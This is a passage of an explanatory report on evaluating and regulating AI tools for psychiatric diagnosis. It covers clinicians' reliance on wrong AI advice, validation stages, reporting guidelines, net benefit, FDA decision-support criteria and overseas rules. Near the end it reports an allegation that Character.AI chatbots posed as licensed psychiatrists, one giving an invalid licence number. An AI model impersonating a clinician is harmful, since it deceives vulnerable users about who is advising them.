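Only wrong advice with facts from the history scored significantly below the unaided score of 0.357. The 95% confidence intervals for the four kinds of wrong advice overlap widely, so the experiment does not show that listing facts is worse than giving no explanation. Wrong advice scored highest when it was explained with prescribing rules, perhaps because a clinician can check a rule against the patient, but this could also be due to chance. *When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021), a letter about the experiment, argues that clinicians above all need to be able to recognise and reject wrong predictions.

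The autism program that Leroy and colleagues tested showed more of its evidence by underlining it in the child's notes, but trainees still made mistakes whenever the program did. Nobody used a version without the underlining, so the experiment cannot show whether the underlining helped trainees or made the bad advice more persuasive.

Written reasons from a language model have produced better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

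When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with the brief format. These figures do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasons helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which may account for part of the gain from that format. The gain remained after statistical adjustment for this difference, but not in an analysis limited to cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The reasons may have led radiologists to accept more correct advice, which would be useful but is different from protecting against GPT-4's errors.

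Getting clinicians to accept correct advice is a problem. Hildt describes software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and warned dispatchers of a possible cardiac arrest without saying why. It detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, yet in a randomised trial its warnings did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation may have contributed, along with poor training and frequent false alarms.

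Information about a tool's accuracy may help users as much as an explanation does. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants used an AI tool accompanied by either its performance figures, the contribution of each feature, or similar examples. Average sensitivity was between 60% and 62% in all three groups, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule.

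### When no later test exposes the error

A biopsy may later show that a radiologist missed a lung tumour, and the hospital can then check what the software had highlighted. If a doctor accepts a diagnosis of major depression for the woman with a past manic episode, no biopsy or scan will reveal the error. Another manic episode might, but it could be years away. If antidepressants fail in the meantime, the doctor may decide her depression is hard to treat, and the next clinician may accept the recorded diagnosis without question.

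Testing and explanation are both harder in psychiatry, because studies of accuracy depend on clinicians' opinions and a doctor rarely gets a clear result that would show which of the software's explanations to distrust. But patients can check many of the reasons the software gives for a psychiatric diagnosis. For example, a patient can say whether she still enjoys seeing her friends, although she couldn't judge a highlighted patch on an X-ray.

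Patients also have a claim to an explanation. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, a survey of 500 people, 72.8% thought it very important to be told when AI had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment. But patients need to know more than that a clinic used AI if they are to challenge a diagnosis. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current ideas of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

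Suppose software flags a man as possibly manic, partly because he slept four hours a night for a week. He cannot argue with a SHAP contribution listed as "sleep: 16 points". If the doctor tells him which statement the software treated as a sign of mania, he can explain that he has a newborn baby and was exhausted. He might also say that the software misinterpreted his words or left out something important. The doctor has to be able to defend the diagnosis without referring to the software's score, because otherwise nobody can answer the patient's objection.

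### What a clinician needs in order to review an output

To correct the woman's diagnosis, the doctor needs to discover that nobody has asked her about mania, which doesn't require following the software's calculation. A useful report would therefore link each symptom to her own words, include any evidence against the suggested diagnosis, and list the alternatives the software had not ruled out and the subjects it had not covered. An entry such as "Past mania: not asked" would help the doctor more than any ranking of the answers that raised her score.

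The doctor also needs to know how often the tool is right for similar patients, and who made the diagnoses used to test it. If the software allows it, the doctor could change an answer and see whether the suggestion changes. If the suggestion were still major depression after the doctor entered ten days of mania, that would be a clear warning.

Under US guidance, developers should make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review, but a doctor could understand that logic and still lack parts of the patient's history. Without the patient's original answers and a list of what the software left out, the doctor can do a reliable review only by interviewing the patient again, so the tool saves little time.

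## The evidence needed before clinical use

A doctor often cannot check a tool's output without repeating the interview, so a clinic needs to know how well the tool works before patients depend on it. Establishing this takes more than one study. Developers can first test the tool on stored data, then on current patients whose care it does not affect, and only then let clinicians act on its suggestions.

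### Tests that do not affect patients

In internal testing, developers set aside some patients from their own dataset and test the finished model on them. A model that fails this test is not worth pursuing. One that passes has learned a pattern that also holds in patients not used to build it, but that pattern may not be a sign of illness.

*Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that sort social media posts into nine categories, including depression, bipolar disorder and suicidal ideation. The best system matched the labels on 93.9% of the posts held back for testing. However, the labels came from the forum where a post appeared or from what its writer claimed, so the system may have learned how people write in a particular forum. The data did not identify the writers, so the same person's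 posts could have been in both the training and the test data.

External validation tests a model on patients from other places or periods. It can show that the model remains accurate in one new setting, but not that it will be accurate in another. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) says that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model". Using stored records also limits what validation can show. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on 9,923 hospital records, but clinicians had already gathered the information in them, so the study could not show whether a model would have obtained it.

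In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients' data, but clinicians do not see its output. The trial reveals practical failures, such as missing answers or a broken link to the record system, and shows how many alarms a clinic should expect each week. Because clinicians do not see the alarms, the trial cannot show how they would respond.

To measure accuracy, researchers also need a reference diagnosis for patients the tool clears. In the primary care example, a tool flagged 248 of 1,000 patients and missed 16 of the 80 with depression. Clinicians could interview everyone it flagged and a random quarter of the 752 it cleared, which would save 564 interviews. On average, they would find four of the missed cases and multiply by four to estimate the total. But they could easily find two or six, and would then estimate the tool's sensitivity at 89% or 73% instead of 80%.

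A trial of a program that interviews patients cannot be completely silent, because patients experience the program's questions. If a patient tells the program about a suicide plan, the trial has to alert a clinician, even though it hides the suggested diagnosis.

### Tests in which clinicians use the tool

The next step is supervised use by a few clinicians, with a colleague reviewing the cases. Researchers can record whether clinicians misread the report, how long they spend on it and when they reject its advice. Such a study is too small to rule out uncommon harms. Even with no serious errors in 200 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

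A randomised trial assigns care with or without the tool by chance, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. Randomising clinicians or whole clinics is often better than randomising patients, because a doctor who asks one patient about bipolar disorder after a prompt from the tool may also ask the next patient, even if that patient was assigned to care without it. A trial can show that the tool improved patients' outcomes, but only for clinics like those that took part.

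Follow-up in routine care covers far more patients, so it can reveal rare harms and gradual loss of accuracy. But without a comparison group, researchers may not be able to tell whether the tool caused a change.

### Guidelines for reporting and appraisal

Five guidelines cover different parts of this sequence. Four tell researchers what to report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether to believe the result.

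| Guideline | Where it fits | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building a model, internal testing and external validation | Intended users, patients, missing data, sample size, and performance in important subgroups |
| PROBAST+AI | Appraising those same studies | Judgements about the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis |
| STARD-AI | Studies comparing a tool's answers with a reference standard | Details of the datasets, the AI test, its evaluation, and bias and fairness |
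| DECIDE-AI | Small-scale use in live care | Safety, and how clinicians work with the tool |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Software version, handling of poor inputs, effect on decisions, and analysis of errors |

Two of TRIPOD+AI's 27 main items are especially useful in psychiatry. If the outcome depends on subjective interpretation, researchers should describe the qualifications of the people who assessed it. They should also report whether they kept those assessors from seeing information that could influence them.

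STARD-AI overlaps with TRIPOD+AI. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* recommends the TRIPOD guideline when a study mainly builds, validates or updates a model that gives each person a probability. The final version of STARD-AI (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*).

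A study could get a full score on a reporting checklist even if its tool missed half of suicidal patients, so the score does not show that the tool is safe. Collins and colleagues state that their checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool". In the social media study, Kallstenius and colleagues disclose where their labels came from, count near-duplicate posts and call their results hypotheses that need external validation. These disclosures help readers see that the system is not ready for clinics.

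*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) contains 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. The second set concerns risk of bias, meaning the potential for systematic error in the reported performance. Users also judge whether the study's patients and setting match the intended use.

*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a 2026 review that used PROBAST+AI, rated a model's evaluation at high risk of bias if any one of the four areas assessed was at high risk. A high-risk rating therefore does not show how far the reported accuracy is from the true accuracy. Nor does a low-risk rating mean that a tool is safe, because a sound study can show that a tool performs badly.

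### How far psychiatric tools have progressed

Most psychiatric models have not got beyond internal testing. The table gives counts from reviews of different kinds of tool.

| Tools reviewed | What the reviewers found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI for mental healthcare, 153 studies | 14% included external validation | Kleine and colleagues, citing an earlier review |
| Diagnostic models using brain imaging | 83.1% at high risk of bias, 71.7% with too few patients, none judged applicable to practice | Morgado, citing an earlier review |
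| Models using phone sensors | 2% of studies included external validation; half had about 60 participants or fewer | Morgado, citing an earlier review |
| Voice models, 37 evaluations | 32% used an independent dataset; none ran a fixed model on new patients before their diagnosis | Muntean-Codrea and colleagues |

At most 17% of the brain imaging models had a low risk of bias, since some of the remainder may have been unclear.

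*Artificial intelligence in mental health care* (Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey, covering 31 reviews published up to May 2025. AUCs from internal testing typically fell between 0.80 and 0.88. External and prospective results were scarce and usually lower. The AUC of one model that used recordings of the brain's electrical activity fell from 0.99 on its development data to 0.73 on outside data. Some of that fall may therefore reflect overfitting rather than a change of patients.

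This survey is a better guide to gaps in the evidence than to the accuracy of the tools. Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reviews, and they took the AUC range largely from one of them. They also excluded research solely on autism, the condition with some of the best-tested commercial tools.

Evidence on language models has similar gaps. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reports a lack of studies validating the models' clinical usefulness. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the models' safety and readiness for use as uncertain.

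Products on sale are not necessarily much better tested. For *AI-enabled clinical decision support tools for mental healthcare*, Kleine, Kokje and colleagues searched for regulated products in 2023 and again in April 2024. They found websites for 84 candidates, seven of which met their criteria. Four of the seven suggested diagnoses, and three helped doctors choose medication.

Kleine and colleagues kept seven of 84 products, but that proportion is not a safety pass rate because they also excluded products that did not use AI, did not address a mental disorder or offered only treatment. More worryingly, they found published external validation for only two of the seven, Cognoa's autism tool and the symptom-checking chatbot Ada Assess. They searched only for peer-reviewed papers that named the product, which left out evidence such as the FDA's summary of the EarliPoint study.

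The review found five papers, and none was a randomised trial. None reported harms or explained the choice of sample size, and only one stated which version of the algorithm it had tested. On average the papers met 52% of the CONSORT-AI items. That score is somewhat harsh, because six of the 51 items concern randomisation. Without those six, the average would be about 59%.

The two papers on Ada Assess show that a broad product can rest on little evidence. In one, six people used the app to diagnose 20 written cases. Agreement with the textbook diagnosis was moderate for adult cases (kappa 0.64) and lower for child and adolescent cases (0.40). The other compared the app's suggestions for 49 outpatients with therapists' diagnoses based on structured interviews. Sensitivity was 65% to 71% for mood disorders but only 22% to 29% for somatoform disorders, which involve distressing physical symptoms.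 Both studies used the self-help version of the app, so neither showed what a clinician would do with its report.

### Designing a sound diagnostic study

Researchers testing a tool that suggests diagnoses for adults who see a doctor about their mood should invite every such patient in turn. They should include those who drink heavily, have chronic pain or already take an antidepressant, because these are the patients a doctor would want help diagnosing.

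A trained clinician should then interview each patient within a few days, since symptoms change, and without seeing the tool's result. A second clinician should independently interview some of the patients, so that readers can compare the tool's errors with ordinary disagreement between clinicians. For disorders that appear over time, the researchers should interview patients again later. A clinician could miss the past manic episode of the woman with low mood in a first interview but might discover it in a later one.

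Before they see any results, researchers should name the subgroups they will analyse and recruit enough people in each. Even 30 depressed patients from a minority group would be too few, because if the tool detected depression in 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group would run from about 63% to 90%.

The results should include every patient who starts the assessment, even those who receive no answer. Canvas Dx reached its reported sensitivity of 98% by excluding children who received no answer. Researchers should report correct, wrong and missing answers separately, along with what happened to the patients in each group.

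Finally, the study should compare clinicians who use the tool with clinicians who do not. In the second group, the software can run without showing clinicians its output. Researchers can then score the clinician alone, the clinician with the tool and the tool alone against the same blind interviews. If the tool alone is accurate but clinicians do no better with it, the problem probably lies in how they use its advice.

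### Why accuracy is not benefit

Whether an accurate tool is worth using depends on what an alarm leads to. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, recommend calculating its net benefit, which subtracts the cost of false alarms from the value of true ones:

net benefit = true alarms − (false alarms × harm of one false alarm relative to the value of one true alarm)

The primary care tool gives 64 true alarms and 184 false ones per 1,000 patients. If a doctor would accept nine unnecessary interviews to find one depressed patient, each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a true one, and the net benefit is 64 − 184/9, or about 44. Interviewing all 1,000 patients would find all 80 with depression but require 920 unnecessary interviews, for a net benefit of 80 − 920/9, or about −22. Interviewing nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the tool is better than either alternative on this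 measure.

Now suppose that the doctor prescribes an antidepressant after every alarm, and that one unnecessary prescription does as much harm as one correct prescription does good. The net benefit is then 64 − 184, or −120, so the practice would be better off without the tool, even though its accuracy has not changed.

This calculation still assumes that the doctor acts on every alarm. If doctors follow up half of the alarms, they interview 32 depressed patients. If they would have recognised 16 of these anyway, the tool has found 16 more. If 12 of those 16 start treatment and a third of the 12 recover because of it, four patients benefit. The practice has also carried out 92 unnecessary interviews. A sensitivity of 80% could thus mean four extra recoveries per 1,000 patients, or none if treatment is unavailable.

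A trial can measure benefit more directly, for example by recording the time from a patient's first appointment to a correct diagnosis, as established by a later blind interview. Patients who never receive the correct diagnosis must stay in the analysis. Otherwise a tool that finds easy cases quickly and misses the rest would appear to shorten the wait.

Another outcome is wrong treatment avoided. For example, researchers could count how many people with bipolar disorder receive an antidepressant alone.

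Missed suicidality is harder to study. Researchers could ask every patient about suicidal thoughts soon after the appointment and count those whose suicidal thoughts the clinician had missed. Because they would have to act on the answers, they must ask after the clinician has made a decision. Suicide attempts are too rare to be the main outcome of most trials. The Vanderbilt trial of suicide-risk alerts recorded no attempts in the 30 days after 596 visits, which is compatible with a true rate of one attempt per 200 visits.

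Trials should measure the burden of false alarms, including clinicians' time, unnecessary referrals, diagnoses that a specialist later withdraws, and longer waits for other patients. Without these figures, researchers could report faster diagnosis for some people and overlook the delays that false alarms caused for others.

### Trials of models that keep changing

Critics object that trials are too slow for software that changes every few months. Suppose a tool raises the share of depressed patients who are correctly diagnosed within three months from 50% to 60%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that improvement needs about 390 depressed patients in each group. In practices where 8% of patients are depressed, researchers would have to assess nearly 10,000 people, and more if the trial randomises whole clinics. The supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time the results appear.

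One way to keep the trial evidence applicable to the product in use is to freeze the version during the trial and keep using it until its successor passes a test. However, patients may miss out on improvements, and a clinic that rents access to a language model may be unable to stop the supplier from replacing the model.

Researchers could instead test a procedure that lets clinics use any version that passes a fixed entry test. Running the old and new versions on the same stored patient data makes differences between them easier to detect. This works for tools that score questionnaires or recordings, but not for a program that interviews patients, because a new version may ask questions that the stored transcripts don't answer. Testing such a program requires new interviews, and simulated patients have so far been a poor substitute for real ones.

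Trials can also be faster. The Vanderbilt record system assigned alerts at random during ordinary visits, and the main outcome was known the same day. A similar trial could quickly show whether clinicians read a diagnostic report and ask about mania, though it would take longer to learn whether patients recover.

Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues propose testing models on patients whose data were not used to develop them before live use, then monitoring the models and retraining them under rules set in advance. Monitoring can detect a decline in performance only after the worse model has been used on some patients, so it cannot replace testing each major update.

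Better reporting would at least show which model a study tested. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) plan to keep revising *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* as the field changes.

The objection is a good reason for quicker tests after an update, but a weak one for skipping the first trial. A trial partly measures how clinicians behave, and those findings still apply when the model changes. Doctors who ignore a side panel will probably ignore a more accurate one. But clinicians might accept wrong advice more readily if the new version is more persuasive, so researchers should test that again.

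### Minimum evidence for three kinds of tool

The table below combines the guidelines and studies above and is not an official standard. Its requirements become stricter as fewer people can notice a mistake.

| Evidence | Screening aid: selects patients for an interview | Diagnostic aid: advises a clinician who interviews the patient | Autonomous tool: diagnoses without a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
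| External validation | Consecutive patients in the intended setting, at two or more outside sites | The same, including patients with several disorders or uncertain diagnoses | The same, in every setting and language of use, with patients using it unaided |
| Reference diagnosis | Blind interview of flagged patients and a random sample of cleared ones | Blind structured interview of every patient, with some repeated by a second clinician | The same, with later interviews to find disorders missed at first |
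| Accuracy results | Missed cases and false alarms at the threshold in use; calibration if it reports probabilities | The same for each diagnosis, plus important alternatives left out | The same, plus failures to recognise urgent danger |
| Subgroups and missing answers | Planned subgroup results; every "no result" counted | The same, with enough patients to detect important differences | The same; no use in groups without adequate results |
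| Silent trial | In the intended setting, with the expected number of alarms | In the intended setting, with checks for missing information | In every intended setting, with a clinician responding to urgent disclosures |
| Supervised use | Check that staff follow up alarms and still notice illness in cleared patients | Check how clinicians respond to both right and wrong advice | A clinician reviews every case before any result takes effect |
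| Randomised trial | Screening with the tool against usual practice, before wide use | Clinicians with the tool against clinicians alone | The tool against assessment by a clinician, and against no assessment where that is the real alternative |
| Main outcomes | Extra cases found and treated; burden of false alarms | Time to correct diagnosis; wrong treatment avoided | Both of these, plus missed suicidality and whether patients reach care |
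| After an update | Repeat the accuracy test on stored and recent patients | The same, plus a check of how clinicians respond | Return to full clinician review until the new version passes |

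## What regulators count as decision support and what they require

The law requires a maker to produce evidence of this kind only if its tool is a medical device. In the United States, some decision support software does not count as a medical device, so its maker can sell it without FDA review, however little testing the maker has done.

### The four US criteria

Congress created the exemption in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The current official reading of it is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January to correct a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but it tells makers how the FDA expects to treat their products. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

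1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

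The first two criteria concern the data. The FDA classes a single blood pressure reading as medical information but a continuous stream of readings as a pattern. It counts an ordinary picture as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A program that analysed a parent's home video for signs of autism would therefore probably fail the first criterion.

Under the third criterion, the software should offer options and leave the judgement to the professional. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that names a single diagnosis when only one is clinically appropriate because the alternatives are highly improbable. For the woman with low mood, bipolar disorder cannot be judged highly improbable until someone has asked about mania, so a report that named only major depression should not qualify. The maker initially decides whether its product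 meets this condition.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers state who should use the tool, for which patients and with what information. They should also explain in plain language how they developed and tested it, and on whom. The output for each patient should show any missing or unexpected information. An opaque model can meet this criterion because the FDA asks for the same explanation however complex the software is, and does not require users to follow every calculation.

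Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias.

### Four psychiatric tools

Applied to four kinds of psychiatric tool, the criteria give these results:

| Tool | Exempt? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses for a psychiatrist, based on written information | Possibly | Whether the psychiatrist can review the basis for the list |
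| Voice screen for depression | No | It analyses a signal |
| Urgent suicide alert | Almost certainly not | It leaves too little time for review |
| Chatbot that diagnoses members of the public | No | Its users are not health professionals |

The list for the psychiatrist is the hardest case. The FDA gives a similar example in which software ranks authorised treatments for depression, using the patient's record and a database of clinical studies. The decision is not urgent, the doctor has enough time and training, and the software identifies the information it takes from the record. The FDA still considers the software a device, because the doctor cannot read the full study reports and the software does not identify the studies that best match the patient or pass on the warnings from the treatments' labels.

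Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA exempts a very similar program that ranks cancer drugs. That program supplies the full reports, the closest studies and the warnings. The maker of the depression list could apparently avoid review by adding the same material, without showing that its ranking is sound.

A list of diagnoses could qualify in the same way if it matched the patient's recorded symptoms to the DSM-5 criteria, noted what was missing and described how the maker had tested it. A language model would have more difficulty qualifying because the FDA expects recommendations to rest on sources the user can identify, and a model trained on undisclosed text can quote the DSM-5 without having based its answer on it.

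The voice screen is not exempt, however well its maker explains it. The FDA's closest example of software that is not exempt analyses coughs or recited sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection. A program that reads only a written transcript of the same conversation might be exempt, although it could make just as many mistakes.

The FDA treats software that raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, as a device. It would not enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future heart disease, but it would if the program predicted an event within 24 hours. The FDA does not mention suicide alerts. The Vanderbilt model, which estimated the risk of a suicide attempt over 30 days, falls between these examples, though the version that interrupted the clinician during a visit is closer to the alarms that the FDA treats as devices.

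The chatbot does not qualify for the exemption, which covers only tools for health professionals. Its legal status also depends on its intended use. The makers of several general chatbots state that their health products are not for diagnosis or treatment, but these statements do not necessarily settle the intended use. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can also show what its maker intends.

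### What happens to tools that are not exempt

A tool that fails a criterion can still reach the market as a device. The FDA has three main routes, and which one applies depends on the device's risk and novelty. A maker can use the 510(k) route if its tool is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires independent proof of safety and effectiveness.

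Gupta (2025), an official who reviews psychiatric diagnostic tools, says in the presentation *FDA Perspective* that new ones may often need the De Novo route because there are few existing products to compare them with. The FDA can then set conditions for the whole category, such as clinical testing before sale and monitoring afterwards.

Makers now have less guidance on that testing. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The agency's decision support guidance, issued three weeks later, still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

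### The advisory committee on autonomous diagnosis

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would initially prescribe to adults with major depression. The FDA then asked about selling it without a prescription, letting it independently diagnose and treat depression, and extending it to several conditions related to sadness.

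Committee members considered all the versions sold without a prescription much riskier than the original, and the last one the riskiest. To diagnose depression, the software would have to rule out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judge severity and detect suicidality. According to the FDA's minutes, the committee believed that current AI cannot do these things reliably.

Before autonomous diagnosis could go ahead, the committee wanted:

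- close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses
- validated ways to rule out other conditions
- extensive data from randomised trials
- a mechanism that stops the program or brings in a person when uncertainty or risk is high

The FDA's summary from the day after the meeting adds that trials should run for a substantial time under independent investigators. It may also be important for trials to show that the autonomous version performs as well as one with human involvement. Members were very uncomfortable with autonomous use by children and adolescents.

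Close agreement with clinicians is a difficult standard to apply because two clinicians often disagree about depression. A maker could meet it by choosing a clinician whose diagnoses tend to match its software's, so the FDA would need to specify structured interviews or a panel of clinicians. The committee's answers also combine the risks of diagnosis and treatment, because the hypothetical chatbot did both. Members might have been less worried about a program that diagnosed depression and then sent the patient to a doctor. The FDA's questions did not cover diagnostic aids that a clinician reviews, which is how developers present most psychiatric tools.

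Since the meeting, the FDA has done more about therapy than about diagnosis. It has admitted Unpacked, Limbic's telephone therapy agent for people with depression, to a pilot scheme called TEMPO, which lets makers sell a device while they collect the evidence for a full application. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, and people with suicidal thoughts or psychotic disorders cannot take part. These details come from *What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device Past FDA* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA authorisation.

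The FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI around the same time. According to Innolitics, it proposes laboratory benchmarks, testing with real users and monitoring after products go on sale. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterward. Neither step permits autonomous psychiatric diagnosis.

### Whether the FDA has authorised any AI for mental health

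In its executive summary for the committee, the FDA stated that it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, which it described as using technologies other than AI.

The same document contradicts this. It counts autism as a mental illness and lists aids for diagnosing autism among the authorised digital mental health devices. Gupta's slides for the meeting name two of these aids, Canvas Dx and EarliPoint. Canvas Dx uses machine learning, a form of AI.

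Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, made a narrower statement at the meeting, where the minutes record her saying that none of the authorised devices involved *generative* AI for mental health. That is compatible with the autism aids, because Canvas Dx produces a score rather than new text. The executive summary may have dropped the word "generative", or it may have counted the autism aids as neurological devices, since the FDA's neurology office reviews them. The FDA's documents do not explain the mismatch. Repeating the broader statement gives the false impression that no AI tool for psychiatric diagnosis has passed FDA review.

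### Approving updates in advance

A maker that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the maker can foresee. In the plan, the maker describes the changes, the tests it will run after each one and the results that would count as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it.

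The FDA approved such a plan for Canvas Dx in 2025. If Cognoa, the tool's maker, moves its two thresholds closer together, fewer families get "no result", but more of the answers may be wrong.

The pass mark in a plan therefore matters. Suppose a plan required only that the positive predictive value stay above 65%, the level Cognoa agreed with the FDA for its main study. In that study, 63 of the 78 positive results were correct (81%). If an update added 30 positive results and 12 of them were correct, 75 of 108 would be correct (69%). The update would pass even though it raised the number of children wrongly flagged from 15 to 33. A plan that also limited false positives, and set separate limits for girls and boys, would protect families better.

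For software that adapts over time, the FDA's executive summary lists further points the agency would examine, including the limits on automatic updates, how the maker will track performance, and how it will tell users about changes.

Language models raise a harder problem, because a maker cannot describe a replacement model that its supplier has not yet built. Innolitics suggests testing a product with several models from the start. Limbic tested its therapy software with four, and session quality varied less when the models ran with Limbic's own controls than when they ran alone. The same approach could support an update plan for a diagnostic interviewer, but the study measured the quality of therapy sessions, so it does not show that diagnoses would stay the same if the model were replaced.

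### Why Kintsugi closed

Kintsugi, a California company, spent seven years developing software to detect depression and anxiety from about 20 seconds of speech. It closed in February 2026 and released most of its technology for anyone to use. Reports differ on how far it got with the FDA.

According to Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), Kintsugi never filed its De Novo application. Nico, in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about startups, describes nearly four years of waiting for clearance, as if the FDA already had an application to review. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, a report for The Verge, writes that the money ran out while the company was "waiting for its final submission".

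Documents from the company and the FDA fit the last account best. *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, the slides that Kintsugi's founder Grace Chang prepared for the advisory committee, lists four one-hour meetings with the FDA, one in each year from 2022 to 2025. All were pre-submission meetings, at which a company seeks advice before it applies. Kintsugi had apparently not yet applied, although one slide mentions a study "in its FDA De Novo submission". In the FDA's transcript, Chang says that the study "is being submitted", and the minutes call the submission "upcoming".

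Kintsugi had therefore not applied by 6 November 2025. In her closing statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang writes that the company "navigated the rigorous path" of De Novo clearance, but she doesn't report a clearance or a refusal. The company most likely ran out of money before it filed, so the FDA had no application to refuse. Only Innolitics states outright that Kintsugi never filed in the last three months.

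According to Nico, Chang said that the FDA process had cost more than $16 million and that finishing it would take another $1 million to $4 million. Chang told the committee that each round of advice could take 100 days or more. She told Hart that much of the time was spent teaching the regulator about AI, and Hart adds that federal government shutdowns caused further delay. Kintsugi had other large costs, including pay packages of $400,000 to $500,000 for engineers.

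It is less clear whether patients lost a useful tool. Kintsugi's published study found a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 74%, according to Nico. If the software were equally accurate when measured against clinicians' diagnoses, then in a primary care practice where 8% of patients are depressed, it would flag 296 of every 1,000 patients, and only 57 of those flagged (19%) would have depression.

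Chang argued to the committee that the FDA was asking for too much certainty. She said that agreement on the structured interview used as the reference standard had a kappa of only 0.28, so even a perfect model would look mediocre. But 0.28 is the figure for ordinary interviews in the DSM-5 field trials, and a structured interview should be more consistent. She also argued that doctors screen for depression and anxiety in only about 4% of primary care visits, so a tool that gave an answer for 65% of patients would raise useful screening 15-fold. For that estimate, she assumed every practice would use the tool on every patient, and she counted wrong answers as useful.

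### Europe, Britain and the American states

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is normally at least a class IIa device, the second-lowest class. An independent body has to assess it before sale. Software that lists diagnoses for psychiatrists could therefore be exempt in the United States and need outside assessment in the EU.

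The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including AI medical devices that need this independent assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties come closer than the American criteria to the conditions for meaningful review, although the Act does not specify how much time a psychiatrist should have for each case.

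The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is using supervised trials to work out what its rules should require, through a scheme called the AI Airlock. Miguel Amador of Complear Health told the FDA's committee that such schemes test products under controlled conditions in real settings, with a regulator supervising, so officials can see early how a product fails.

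Some American states have gone further than the FDA in restricting AI. Illinois banned therapy provided by AI in August 2025 and Rhode Island followed in June 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The Illinois law defines therapy to include services that diagnose a person's mental health. It also forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental states. On a plain reading, an Illinois therapist could not use a voice screen for depression during sessions even if the FDA had authorised it.

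States can also act against chatbots that are presented as clinicians, whether or not the FDA considers them devices. Steptoe reports that Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May for the unauthorised practice of medicine, alleging that its bots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number.

### Too strict or too lenient

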